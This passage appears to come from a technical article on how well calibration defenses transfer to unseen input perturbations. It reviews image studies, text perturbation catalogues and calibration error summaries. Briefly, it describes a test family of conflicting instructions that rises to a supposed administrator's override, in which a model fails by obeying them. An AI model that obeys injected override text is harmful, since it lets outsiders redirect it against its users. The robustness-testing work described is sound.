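The result depends on which features the held-out type shares with the training types. Missing letters also produce non-words, so this defense would probably lower the model's confidence on them about as much as on swapped letters, even if the right amount is different.

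### When confidence fails to follow accuracy

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) measured something close to this with images in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to sort photographs into broad categories using only some of the subtypes in each, then tested them on other subtypes. For example, a network might learn "vehicle" from airplanes and cars and "animal" from birds and cats, then be tested on ships and deer. This is only an analogue of a perturbation test, because the test inputs are unaltered photographs of unfamiliar things. But as in a perturbation test, the set of possible answers stays fixed while the inputs change in a way that training did not cover.

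The experiments covered five benchmarks with up to five network designs on each, for 22 combinations in total. On four of the benchmarks, accuracy was 29 to 40 points lower on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. On the fifth, built from the species catalogue iNaturalist, it was 7 to 13 points lower. Mean confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on 25 ImageNet categories went from 91.0% accuracy to 60.7%, while its confidence fell from 93.4% to 82.3% and its ECE rose from 2.5% to 21.7%.

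These figures alone don't show that the networks handle unfamiliar subtypes worse than other kinds of change, since any change that lowers accuracy by 30 points might lower confidence by only 11. Su and colleagues therefore compared unseen subtypes with image corruption at matched accuracy loss, using only ResNet-50. They applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at all five severities to photographs of seen subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between severities to find where accuracy fell as much as it did on unseen subtypes, and recorded the drop in confidence at that point. They then averaged these drops over all the corruptions that could lower accuracy that much.

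| Benchmark | Accuracy lost, about | Confidence lost to corruption | Confidence lost to unseen subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ImageNet categories | 30 points | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Living-17 (animals) | 32 points | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Nonliving-26 (objects) | 39 points | 23.1 | 16.2 |
| 25 iNaturalist orders | 13 points | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| Average | 28 points | 17.3 | 9.9 |

Confidence fell by 17.3 points under corruption and by 9.9 points on unseen subtypes, for the same loss of accuracy. The network's confidence drops on a blurred photograph because the image looks wrong, though not far enough, and it drops much less on a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal, which looks normal. The iNaturalist row is the weakest evidence, because only three of the 15 corruptions were mild enough to match its small loss of accuracy.

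Text perturbations could fall into similar groups. Typos and stray symbols are visible damage, but a fluent paraphrase or a plausible irrelevant sentence looks like normal text. If so, a defense trained only on visible damage would be least reliable on perturbations that leave the text looking normal. This study did not test that, and it lists language models among the untested cases.

One of their control experiments also weakens the comparison for language models. They repeated the test on the ImageNet categories with a network pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs. For each point of accuracy lost, this network lost 0.52 points of confidence on unseen subtypes and 0.56 under corruption, compared with 0.37 and 0.76 for the network trained from scratch. Pretraining nearly removed the difference between the two kinds of change, but the network was still overconfident. Language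 models are pretrained on far more data, so the overconfidence is more likely to carry over to them than the difference is.

Su and colleagues then tried recalibration by fitting a temperature on seen subtypes, using images held out from training, and applying it to the unseen subtypes.

| Benchmark (ResNet-50) | Seen ECE before | Seen ECE after | Unseen ECE before | Unseen ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
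| 25 ImageNet categories | 2.5% | 1.4% | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Living-17 | 4.5% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 19.6% |
| Nonliving-26 | 4.4% | 1.6% | 26.5% | 18.7% |
| 25 iNaturalist orders | 10.3% | 1.4% | 19.3% | 8.3% |

The temperature reduced ECE on unseen subtypes everywhere, so part of the correction transferred. In percentage points, it reduced ECE even more on unseen subtypes than on seen ones, because there was much more error to remove. But a developer who looked only at the seen columns would expect an ECE of 1% or 2%, when the actual figure on unseen subtypes is between 8% and 20%. A seen score can exaggerate both how much a defense improves calibration and how good calibration is once the defense is in place. In this study, the second problem is by far the larger.

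Su and colleagues removed most of the overconfidence on unseen subtypes by fitting a single temperature to them, and ECE on them fell to between 2% and 5%. That temperature was much higher than the one for seen subtypes (about 2 to 3, against 1.2 to 1.7), and it raised ECE on the seen subtypes to about 10%. It would therefore have to apply only to unfamiliar inputs, which the networks could barely identify. A confidence threshold that flagged the least confident 5% of photographs of seen subtypes caught only 12% to 16% of the unseen ones on the ImageNet-based benchmarks and 6% on iNaturalist.

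### Choosing the defense by its seen score

A team that picks the defense with the best score on seen perturbations gets the one with the largest total gain, which may also have the largest specific gain.

Suppose a team has five candidates. Their transferable gains vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their specific gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The seen gain is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2} \approx 2.24$ points. If the gains follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which is a lead of 2.6 points. The part of this lead that comes from transferable gain is

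$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2} = \frac{1}{1+4} = \frac{1}{5}$$

where $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the transferable and specific gains. The winner leads the average candidate by 2.6 points on seen perturbations but by only 0.5 on unseen ones.

This 2.6-point lead on seen perturbations is real, so extra test data doesn't shrink it, unlike a lucky lead that comes from picking a defense by its held-out scores.

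The defense that scores best on seen perturbations can even do worse on unseen ones, on average, than a defense picked at random. This can happen if defenses that fit the training types more closely also transfer less, so that their specific and transferable gains have a negative correlation $\rho$. The winner's expected lead in transferable gain is proportional to $\sigma_T + \rho\,\sigma_S$, which is negative with the numbers above when $\rho$ is below −0.5. Selecting on a separate validation family avoids the problem, since no candidate has a specific gain there.

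### Can varied training data transfer?

Defenders of training on perturbations can reasonably reply that variety helps. A defense trained on only one kind of typo will learn features specific to that typo, but one trained on many different perturbations can't rely on any single feature. With enough variety, it may have to learn something general about when the model is likely to be wrong.

Su and colleagues found some support for this. When they increased the number of seen subtypes per category from one to four, keeping the number of images fixed, the difference in ECE between unseen and seen subtypes shrank from 30.6 points to 22.6. In their main experiment, the network had seen 117 subtypes of dog, and its ECE on unseen dogs was 2.2%. It had seen three subtypes of big cat, and on unseen big cats its accuracy was 5.3% and its ECE was 80.6%. But variety was not enough in MNIST-C, where training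 on 30 corruptions helped so little on the one left out.

A more direct test for calibration comes from Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*. Their method replaces the single temperature with one that depends on the input:

1. Divide the calibration data into domains. On ImageNet-C, each corruption at each severity is one domain, and clean images are another, which makes 76.
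2. Fit a separate temperature for each domain.
3. Run every calibration image through the network and record its features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts a domain's temperature from the features of its images.
5. For a new image, compute the features, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

The method deliberately trains a regression to recognize the marks that heavy corruption leaves in an image's features and to assign such images a higher temperature. No one needs to identify the corruption at test time.

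In their main ImageNet-C experiment, they fitted the method on clean images and on severities 1 and 5, and held out severities 2, 3 and 4. Averaged over their four networks, ECE on the held-out severities was 6.0% without recalibration, 5.3% with a single temperature and 4.2% with predicted temperatures. However, the held-out severities lie between two that the method had trained on, so this is an easy kind of novelty. In an appendix, they fitted the method on clean images and severities 1 to 4 and tested it on severity 5. The averages over the same four networks are:

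| Recalibration | ECE on seen severities | ECE on held-out severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| Single temperature | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| Predicted temperatures | 3.9% | 7.0% |

For three of the four networks, a single temperature improved calibration on the seen severities but made it worse on the held-out one, though only slightly for one of the three. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that temperature scaling raised calibration error on eight corruption types, including snow and JPEG compression, and *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that temperature scaling works less well as corruption gets more severe.

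Predicted temperatures did better, and on average most of their improvement carried over to the held-out severity 5. EfficientNet-b1 was the only one of the four networks whose ECE they raised at that severity, from 6.4% to 8.3%. It was also the network they helped most on the seen severities, where they cut its ECE from 6.7% to 4.0%.

The best evidence for transfer in their study comes from microscope images of cells, where each domain is a separate laboratory experiment. They fitted the method on four experiments and tested it on 14 others. For the ResNeXt-50 network, ECE on the new experiments was 20.7% without recalibration, 11.8% with a single temperature and 5.1% with predicted temperatures. With predicted temperatures, ECE on new images from the four seen experiments was 3.1%. The score on seen experiments slightly overstated how well the method works on new ones, but nearly all of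 the improvement carried over to them.

Both results are consistent with a bound that Yu, Bates and colleagues derive. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far a fitted calibration map is, on average, from the best possible map for a given domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \sum_k \alpha_k\,\varepsilon_k \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(\text{mixture},\text{new}) \;+\; \lambda$$

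The first term is the average error on the seen domains, with weights $\alpha_k$ that make their mixture resemble the new domain as closely as possible. The second is the remaining distance between that mixture and the new domain. The third, $\lambda$, is small if some single map works well for both the mixture and the new domain. Good results on seen perturbations can make only the first term small. More varied training data helps because some mixture is then more likely to be close to the new inputs. A new cell experiment may well be close to a mixture of old ones, whereas a paraphrase is probably far from any mixture of typos. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a defense may still do well on a distant perturbation, but its scores on seen perturbations don't guarantee it.

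Neither ImageNet-C experiment holds out a whole corruption type, so they don't show whether the method works on an unfamiliar type. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, consider it impractical to assume that developers will have several domains that reliably capture the changes their model will face.

Their own comparison covers 420 models and eight tasks, with realistic changes such as a new mammography scanner, a different hospital or photographs of unseen subtypes. They combined five training methods with ten recalibration methods. Methods designed for calibration under shift were not clearly better than simple ones. One of the methods designed for shift adjusts the temperature according to how far an input lies from the training data. It helped a lot on mammograms, changed little on several other tasks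 and made calibration worse on tissue slides when combined with certain recalibration methods.

Adding a few irrelevant images to the calibration data helped most consistently. Roschewitz and colleagues labeled photographs of textures with an equal probability for every class and mixed them in at about 10% of the size of the calibration set. Recalibration methods that used the textures had the lowest calibration error under shift across the eight tasks, even on X-rays and tissue slides, which look nothing like the textures. The methods did not differ significantly when they all used the textures.

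So a defense can transfer without training on anything that resembles the test data. This is probably because fitting on texture images penalizes confident answers, which raises the temperature and lowers confidence on every input. Lower confidence helps wherever a change of input makes the model overconfident, whatever the type of change. But on several tasks it also made calibration on ordinary test data worse, sometimes substantially. A developer who used scores on familiar data to choose between temperature scaling with and without textures would often have picked the version that does worse under shift.

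The improvement may be slightly overstated, because Roschewitz and colleagues chose 10% after comparing how several amounts affected both shifted and ordinary data. The benefit also depends on the model. For ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, adding textures often made calibration worse under shift. Averaging already tends to lower confidence, so the extra correction may have lowered it too far.

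## How different must the held-out perturbations be?

If a defense is trained on swapped letters and tested on missing letters, the held-out type differs little from the training type, because both kinds of typo produce non-words. Image researchers ran into the same problem in a less obvious form, and one group found a way to measure it.

### Shifted photographs that look blurred

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, took care to keep the test corruptions out of training. Their method makes altered copies of each training photograph:

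1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image or shifting it sideways, and apply them one after another.
2. Do this three times and overlay the three results with random weights.
3. Blend the overlay with the original photograph, again with a random weight.
4. Make a second altered copy the same way, and train the network on the original with a consistency loss over all three images.

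The loss adds to the usual training loss a multiple of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the network's three sets of output probabilities are. With $M$ the average of the three,

$$\text{JS}(p_1;p_2;p_3) = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\text{KL}[p_1\|M] + \text{KL}[p_2\|M] + \text{KL}[p_3\|M]\bigr)$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions match and grows as they separate. Besides removing the operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues used no noise or blur. Their tests included CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10-C, its version with the ImageNet-C corruptions. Averaged over four network designs, AugMix cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%.

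In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) questioned whether removing the named corruptions was enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with image copies altered using a single operation and overlaid as AugMix does, then tested them all on motion blur, which none had trained on. Networks trained on geometric operations, such as shifts, did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained on colour operations did no better.

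Several copies of a photograph, each shifted by a few pixels and laid over the others, look like a photograph taken with a moving camera. So the network trained on something very close to motion blur, even though the developer never used motion blur itself.

### The minimal sample distance

To measure closeness, Mintun and colleagues needed a way to compare operations instead of images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with only the standard flips and crops, and used its last hidden layer, a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$ for each image $x$, as a description of what the image looks like. They describe an operation $t$ by the average change it makes to that list:

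$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\bigr]$$

Two perturbations are close if they shift the features of ordinary photographs in the same direction by the same amount, even if their code is different.

A training method produces a range of operations, and comparing their average with a corruption is a poor way to measure how far that corruption is from the training data. Mintun and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise (random pixels turned black, white or another extreme value) and motion blur, then tested it on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy images, the mixture's average moved steadily away from impulse noise, but the network's error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. Networks memorize rare examples well, so a few training images similar to the corruption are enough to keep the error low.

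They therefore proposed the *minimal sample distance*. Draw a large set $\mathbb{A}$ of operations from the training method $p_a$, and find the one closest to the average of the corruption $p_c$:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \bigl\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \bigr\|$$

Suppose for simplicity that the feature is a single number, with the corruption at 10 and four sampled operations at 0, 0, 0 and 9. The average of the samples is 2.25, which is 7.75 away from the corruption. The minimal sample distance is only 1, because the closest sample is at 9.

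To test whether the distance predicts error, Mintun and colleagues trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations, five geometric and four based on colour. For each corruption in CIFAR-10-C, they ranked the combinations by minimal sample distance and by the network's error, and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). It was lowest for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). They suggest that the correlation is low for brightness because it is a single simple property that varies a lot between photographs, so the features may represent it badly. A feature network with a different design gave similar correlations.

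Despite their names, Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of training images, and *glass blur* were also close by this distance. Glass blur moves pixels around at random, and it affects these networks more like noise than like blur.

### Ten corruptions chosen to be far away

If closeness explains much of the gain on ImageNet-C, the gain should shrink on corruptions that are far from it. Mintun and colleagues built such a set in four steps:

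1. They wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and obscuring patterns, at ten severities each, and kept every image recognizable to a person.
2. They sampled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, accepting only sets on which an ordinary network's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For each candidate set, they measured how far each new corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C, and averaged those distances.
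4. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance.

Step 2 matters because harsher distortions usually lie farther away. Without it, the procedure would mostly have picked the hardest corruptions, and any rise in error could have come from difficulty instead of unfamiliarity. They also fixed the selection before seeing how any training method performed on it. They made one set for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10.

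| Data and training method | Error, usual corruptions | Error, dissimilar corruptions | Gain over ordinary training, usual | Gain, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 27.0% | 27.1% | | |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAugment | 19.4% | 21.0% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, AugMix | 11.1% | 16.0% | 15.9 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian | 17.0% | 23.8% | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
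| ImageNet, AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |

AugMix's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.1% to 16.0% while the ordinary network's stayed at 27%, so AugMix kept about 70% of its gain over that network. Patch Gaussian kept a third of its gain on CIFAR-10 and an eighth on ImageNet. The two methods look equally good on ImageNet-C, so a developer using it to choose between them would have no reason to prefer AugMix, which generalizes better.

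Mintun and colleagues checked whether the new ImageNet corruptions are simply harder in some way that an ordinary ResNet-50 does not reveal. They tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more training data or a different design. The networks' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points, with no consistent rise.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends heavily on which ten corruptions were chosen. All the training methods did well on *blue noise sample*, which resembles impulse noise even though the distance measure put it far away. Without that corruption and the checkerboard one, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have ImageNet errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training, so their apparent transfer came almost entirely from those two corruptions. AugMix kept a lead of about three points.

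Mintun and colleagues treat training operations as a training set and corruptions as a test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten operations in several methods and 15 corruptions, so they argue that developers need a separate validation set of dissimilar corruptions. They add that ImageNet-C's own four validation types would not work well because they are perceptually similar to the test types. Gaussian blur, for instance, is close to the four test blurs. The benchmark's rule therefore allows developers to tune on corruptions very similar to those in the test.

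### Does AugMix's calibration survive?

All these results concern accuracy, but Hendrycks and colleagues also measured calibration. They used the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence $c$ and accuracy before averaging:

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\bigl[(P(Y=\hat Y \mid C=c) - c)^2\bigr]}$$

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more. With the same bins, it is never smaller than expected calibration error (ECE). AugMix reportedly lowered it on both clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C.

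Later measurements have mostly used the same corruption types. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports an ECE of about 4.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 10.7% on CIFAR-100-C for ensembles trained with AugMix. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) includes AugMix in its experiments and averages ECE over the usual corruption types and severities. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) also evaluates on the CIFAR corruptions. On every benchmark, one of its own training variants improved calibration and another worsened it, so training on altered images does not always improve calibration.

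*NoisyMix* (2022) comes closer to a test on dissimilar inputs. It measures calibration on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and reports a lower calibration error for its method than for ordinary training or other ways of altering images. This supports the view that training on altered images can help calibration beyond the usual corruptions. However, a drawing of a dog differs from a photograph of one by much more than a pixel-level corruption, and the result concerns a different method from AugMix. These studies do not settle whether AugMix's calibration gain survives on Mintun's ten corruptions.

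There is some reason to expect AugMix's calibration benefit to shrink on dissimilar corruptions, since its consistency loss favours steady confidence. Suppose a network with AugMix's CIFAR-10 error rates were perfectly calibrated on the usual corruptions, with a mean confidence of 88.9%. If its confidence stayed there on the dissimilar ones, where accuracy is 84.0%, its ECE would be at least 4.9%. Its confidence might fall instead. Rerunning an existing test would be enough to measure this.

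### How catalogues of text perturbations draw their families

Language-model testing has no equivalent of the 15 standard corruptions, and three projects from 2026 group text perturbations differently. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters the questions in existing benchmarks to measure how much accuracy models lose. Tran's catalogue, *perturber*, supplies altered text for others to use in tests. Samira Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applies graded changes to 100 grade-school mathematics problems.

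| | Romanou and colleagues | Tran | Golsefid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 4 | 11, one of which is unaltered text | 7, one of which makes the question unanswerable |
| Basis for grouping | Which part of the prompt changes | Which surface the edit acts on, and what it does to the tokens | Which ability it puts under stress |
| Where typos sit | With dropped stop words, split or merged words and extra spaces | With the same, plus synonyms and missing apostrophes | With other misspellings and corrupted words |
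| Strength | One default setting per type | Adjustable settings for some types | Five measured levels |

Each basis suits its own project, but none guarantees that a held-out family is far from the others. A tester who follows Tran's catalogue might train a defense on the word-level family and hold out the formatting family. The word-level family includes a type that inserts runs of spaces between tokens, and the formatting family includes one that doubles some of the spaces between words. Tran notes the resemblance in the entry for the formatting type. Similarly, the paraphrasing family includes a rewrite with natural typos, which may have more in common with the typos in the word-level family than with any other paraphrase.

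Conversely, perturbation types in the same family can behave very differently. Romanou and colleagues group three kinds of padding, adding five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt. For Qwen-8b, a small open model, the quotation marks lowered average accuracy from 78.5% to 62.0%, while the line breaks lowered it to 76.9% and the spaces left it at 78.5%. A defense tested only on spaces would have almost nothing to defend against, but its developers could still report success on "padding".

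Tran's account of what each perturbation does to the tokens is the most useful of the three for judging distance. A typo splits a common word into rare pieces. Replacing a letter with its look-alike from another alphabet does the same, although a reader sees no change. Reordering a sentence keeps its words whole but changes how they relate to each other. These are explanations rather than measurements. In Tran's examples of answers that turned from right to wrong, some edits lengthened the token sequence and others left its length unchanged, and Tran makes no claim about which property causes the errors.

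### Checking that the right answer survives

Perturbations that differ more from the training ones are more likely to change a question's correct answer, and even a few such changes distort a calibration score. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence, and a perturbation changes the correct answer to 5% of the questions without anyone noticing. The model answers the altered questions, but the tester grades those answers against the old key. Measured accuracy falls to 85.5%, and the model appears overconfident by 4.5 points even though its confidence still matches its true accuracy.

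The three projects check for this in different ways, and they don't check for the same thing. Romanou and colleagues check whether the expected answer is still correct and whether the information needed to reach it is still there. They concentrated on the four riskiest perturbation types: typos, dropped stop words, split words and merged words. Three expert annotators labelled 35 samples for each combination of benchmark and type, and a language model judged 100 for each. The model found five failures in 2,400 samples, including a split "greater than" and a deleted "of" that made a quantity ambiguous. It agreed with the annotators 94% of the time. Their typo generator does not alter equations.

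Tran's judge applied a stricter test, whether the *meaning* stayed the same. That may be why it passed only 74% of word-level changes, while 99.8% of broadly similar changes passed the test of Romanou and colleagues. Tran's figure also comes from only six input texts. For calibration, the relevant question is whether the correct answer stays the same, since a change of tone or emphasis does no harm if the answer key still applies.

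A judge could also pass everything because the perturbation barely altered the text. Tran guards against this by reporting edit distance, the amount of text that changed, alongside the judge's verdict. Comparing the two texts' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their content, would have added little independent information because embedding similarity largely tracked the judge's verdict.

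Golsefid filters the altered problems before testing. The first check confirms that each altered problem keeps its numbers. For four of the families, a model then checks that the altered text still implies the original, and for most families another judge looks for specific faults, such as an "irrelevant" sentence that turns out to be relevant. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. The filters rejected about one in five, which suggests that an unfiltered generator would produce unusable tests about that often, at least at the higher severities this one aimed for. No human checked a sample of the verdicts, which Golsefid lists as a limitation.

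### Severity as requested and as measured

A tester who asks a generator for severe paraphrases may get mild ones. Golsefid therefore records each test at the level it reached. A candidate requested at level 3 that measures as level 2 counts as level 2. For most families, the measure is the share of the character sequence that changed:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the original and altered texts. Applied to the four alterations of "Which planet has the most moons?" from the first section, it gives:

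| Alteration | Score |
|---|---|
| Two words with swapped letters | 0.06 |
| Unrelated sentence in front | 0.38 |
| Paraphrase | 0.40 |
| All capitals | 0.78 |

By this measure, capital letters are the most severe change and typos the mildest. Golsefid gives each family its own bands, so level 3 covers a different range of scores for misspellings than for paraphrases. Two families need other scales. Conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion (level 1) to a supposed administrator's override (level 5), and unanswerable questions come in five kinds instead of five strengths.

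Family-specific bands order the tests within a family, but they don't make level 3 equally hard across families. Golsefid records the first level at which a model's accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on unaltered problems. GPT-4o-mini fell below that threshold at level 1 for irrelevant sentences, but never for paraphrases or misspellings. Phi4-mini, a small open model, fell below it at level 2 for misspellings and never for irrelevant sentences.

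The other two projects work with requested severity. The default typo setting of Romanou and colleagues gives each word a 50% chance of alteration, compared with rates of 5% and 10% in Yu and colleagues' French benchmark, but both sets would appear as "typos" in a table of results. Mintun's solution is to choose severities so that an undefended model makes about the same number of errors on each set. This also works for text, and it makes calibration results easier to interpret. If the undefended model loses ten points of accuracy on both the familiar and the unfamiliar perturbations, a difference in the defended model's ECE cannot come from one set being harder overall.

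### An audit that separated new sentences from new kinds

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) did split its held-out families by how they work. Balogh trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them zero. The training aimed to make the features respond more evenly to small changes that matter, such as "3 doses" becoming "8 doses". It used 16 families of sentence pairs, and Balogh then tested the same autoencoders on families from a pool of a hundred.

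Balogh first removed 16 families that were used in training and six that exactly duplicated others, then counted seven negation families as one because they shared their weakest pairs. Of the 72 families left, 54 had new sentences of kinds seen in training, and 18 had mechanics that did not overlap with any training family. The score is the average movement of the features on the fifth of sentence pairs where they move least. The table shows how much the special training raised it.

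| Language model | 16 training families | 54 families of seen kinds | 18 families of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.056 | +0.016 | +0.026 |
| Gemma 2 | +0.133 | +0.026 | +0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.131 | +0.036 | +0.040 |

Among held-out families, the gain was no smaller on new kinds of perturbation than on seen kinds, which Balogh takes as evidence that it comes from the learned features rather than the particular list of families. But both held-out gains were between a fifth and a half of the gain on the training families. This comparison is rough because the sentences differ between columns, but it suggests that a sizeable part of the gain is specific to the training families, which comparing only the two held-out groups would miss.

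The two groups may also be less distinct than they look. Balogh's examples of new kinds include unit reformatting, temporal shifts and word-order alternations, while the training families include units of measure, date changes and word order. Balogh sorted the families by their mechanics and doesn't report how far apart they are. If several of the 18 are close to a training family, we would expect equal gains on both groups.

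The score in these results measures how strongly features respond, not whether confidence matches accuracy, and most of the changes in Balogh's pairs alter the meaning on purpose. A calibration test can still follow the same procedure of removing duplicates, separating new examples from new mechanisms, and reporting the two groups side by side with the training families.

### A proposed split into near and far families

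Held-out perturbation types can be split into near and far, assuming a defense trained on one kind of spelling noise, swapped letters. A type is *near* if, like swapped letters, it alters the question's words so that they are tokenized into unfamiliar pieces. It is *far* if it leaves those words intact or changes another part of the prompt. This split is the author's proposal, not an established standard, and is based on reasoning about tokens rather than on measurements of how well defenses transfer.

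| Held-out type | Set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing letters, hits on a neighbouring key | Near | They break familiar words into rare pieces, as swapped letters do |
| Split or merged words | Near | The pieces are unfamiliar even though every letter is right |
| Look-alike characters, digits for letters, missing vowels | Near | Tran puts them in another family, but they affect words in the same way |
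| Typos written by a language model | Near | Tran groups them with paraphrases, but the result is still misspelled |
| All capitals | Near | The change of case alters the tokens of almost every word |
| Dropped stop words | Far | Two of the catalogues group them with typos, but every remaining word is intact |
| Real-word errors ("their" for "there") | Far | A person sees a spelling mistake, but each word is a common one |
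| Paraphrases | Far | The text is fluent and shows no sign of damage |
| Unrelated sentences | Far | The question itself does not change |
| Quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt | Far | The change lies outside the question |
| Conflicting instructions | Far | The model may fail by obeying them, even if it understands the question |

Extra spaces could go in either set. Romanou and colleagues insert spaces that can follow any character, which cuts words apart, so these belong in the near set. Spaces added only between words leave them whole, so these belong in the far set. In doubtful cases, the tester should choose the near set, because a near type in the far set makes the defense look more general than it is, while a far type in the near set only makes the near score worse.

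The near score estimates how well the defense will handle the varied typos real users make, and the far score estimates how well it will handle changes its developers did not think of. Averaging the two would hide the failure of a defense that does very well on near perturbations but nothing for far ones. Following Mintun and colleagues' point about validation, the tester should also tune on one far family and test on another, for example by choosing settings with dropped stop words and testing on padding and unrelated sentences.

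The perturbations also need to match in difficulty, which is hard to achieve with the far set. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 4.3 points and dropped stop words lowered it by 4.6, so those two are well matched. None of the three kinds of paraphrase lowered it by more than 0.4 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may be robust to paraphrase, or that paraphrases written by a language model may make the questions easier by standardizing the wording. Either way, an undefended model that is well calibrated on clean questions would probably stay so on these paraphrases, and a defense would score well on the far set even if it had no effect. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost about five points on the same paraphrases, so the tester has to check the match for each model.

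A tester can check the table's placements by adapting the minimal sample distance to text. One way is to run a few hundred questions through the undefended model, both clean and perturbed, record its activations at the final token, and average the change that each perturbation causes. The smallest distance between a held-out type and any training perturbation then shows whether the type is as far away as the table places it. The adaptation has two weak points. Mintun's feature network had never trained on the operations it measured, but a pretrained language model's training data included millions of typos, so typos may barely change its activations. An added sentence may also change the activations just by making the prompt longer.

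Where someone has measured transfer, it is the better evidence. If defenses trained on swapped letters calibrate several models as well on dropped stop words as on missing letters, at matched difficulty, then dropped stop words belong in the near set, regardless of how dropping them changes the tokens.

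## What do average, per-severity and worst-group calibration error each show?

A test on held-out perturbations produces a grid of calibration errors, with a row for each perturbation family and a column for each severity. A developer choosing between two defenses will usually want a single number from this grid, and how they compute it can determine which defense ranks higher.

Suppose a team trains two defenses on typos, then tests both on typos and three held-out perturbation families, with 1,000 questions per family. The table gives expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

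| Family | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| Typos (seen) | 2 | 9 |
| Rewording | 4 | 10 |
| Formatting | 6 | 11 |
| Distractors (unrelated sentences) | 20 | 12 |
| **Average of the three held-out families** | 10 | 11 |
| **Worst family** | 20 | 12 |

A wins by seven points on the seen family and by one point on the held-out average, but loses by eight points on the worst family.

### Five summaries of one grid

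Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not. For any set of answers $Q$, the excess confidence in bin $m$ is

$$D_m(Q) = \sum_{i \in Q,\ i \in \text{bin } m} (c_i - y_i)$$

which is positive when the model is overconfident in that bin and negative when it is underconfident. The ECE of the set is then

$$\text{ECE}(Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_m \bigl|D_m(Q)\bigr|$$

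This is the usual formula in another form, because the gap between confidence and accuracy in a bin, multiplied by the number of answers there, is $|D_m|$. Let $Q_{gs}$ be the answers to questions altered by family $g$ at severity $s$, and $Q_g$ all the answers for family $g$. With $G$ families, the five common summaries are:

| Summary | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | $\text{ECE}(\text{all answers})$ | Error on the test's own mixture of perturbations |
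| Average ECE | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \text{ECE}(Q_g)$ | Error on a typical family |
| ECE at severity $s$ | $\frac{1}{G}\sum_g \text{ECE}(Q_{gs})$ | One point on a curve of error against severity |
| Worst-family ECE | $\max_g \text{ECE}(Q_g)$ | Error on the family the defense handles worst |
| Worst-cell ECE | $\max_{g,s} \text{ECE}(Q_{gs})$ | Error on the worst family at its worst severity |

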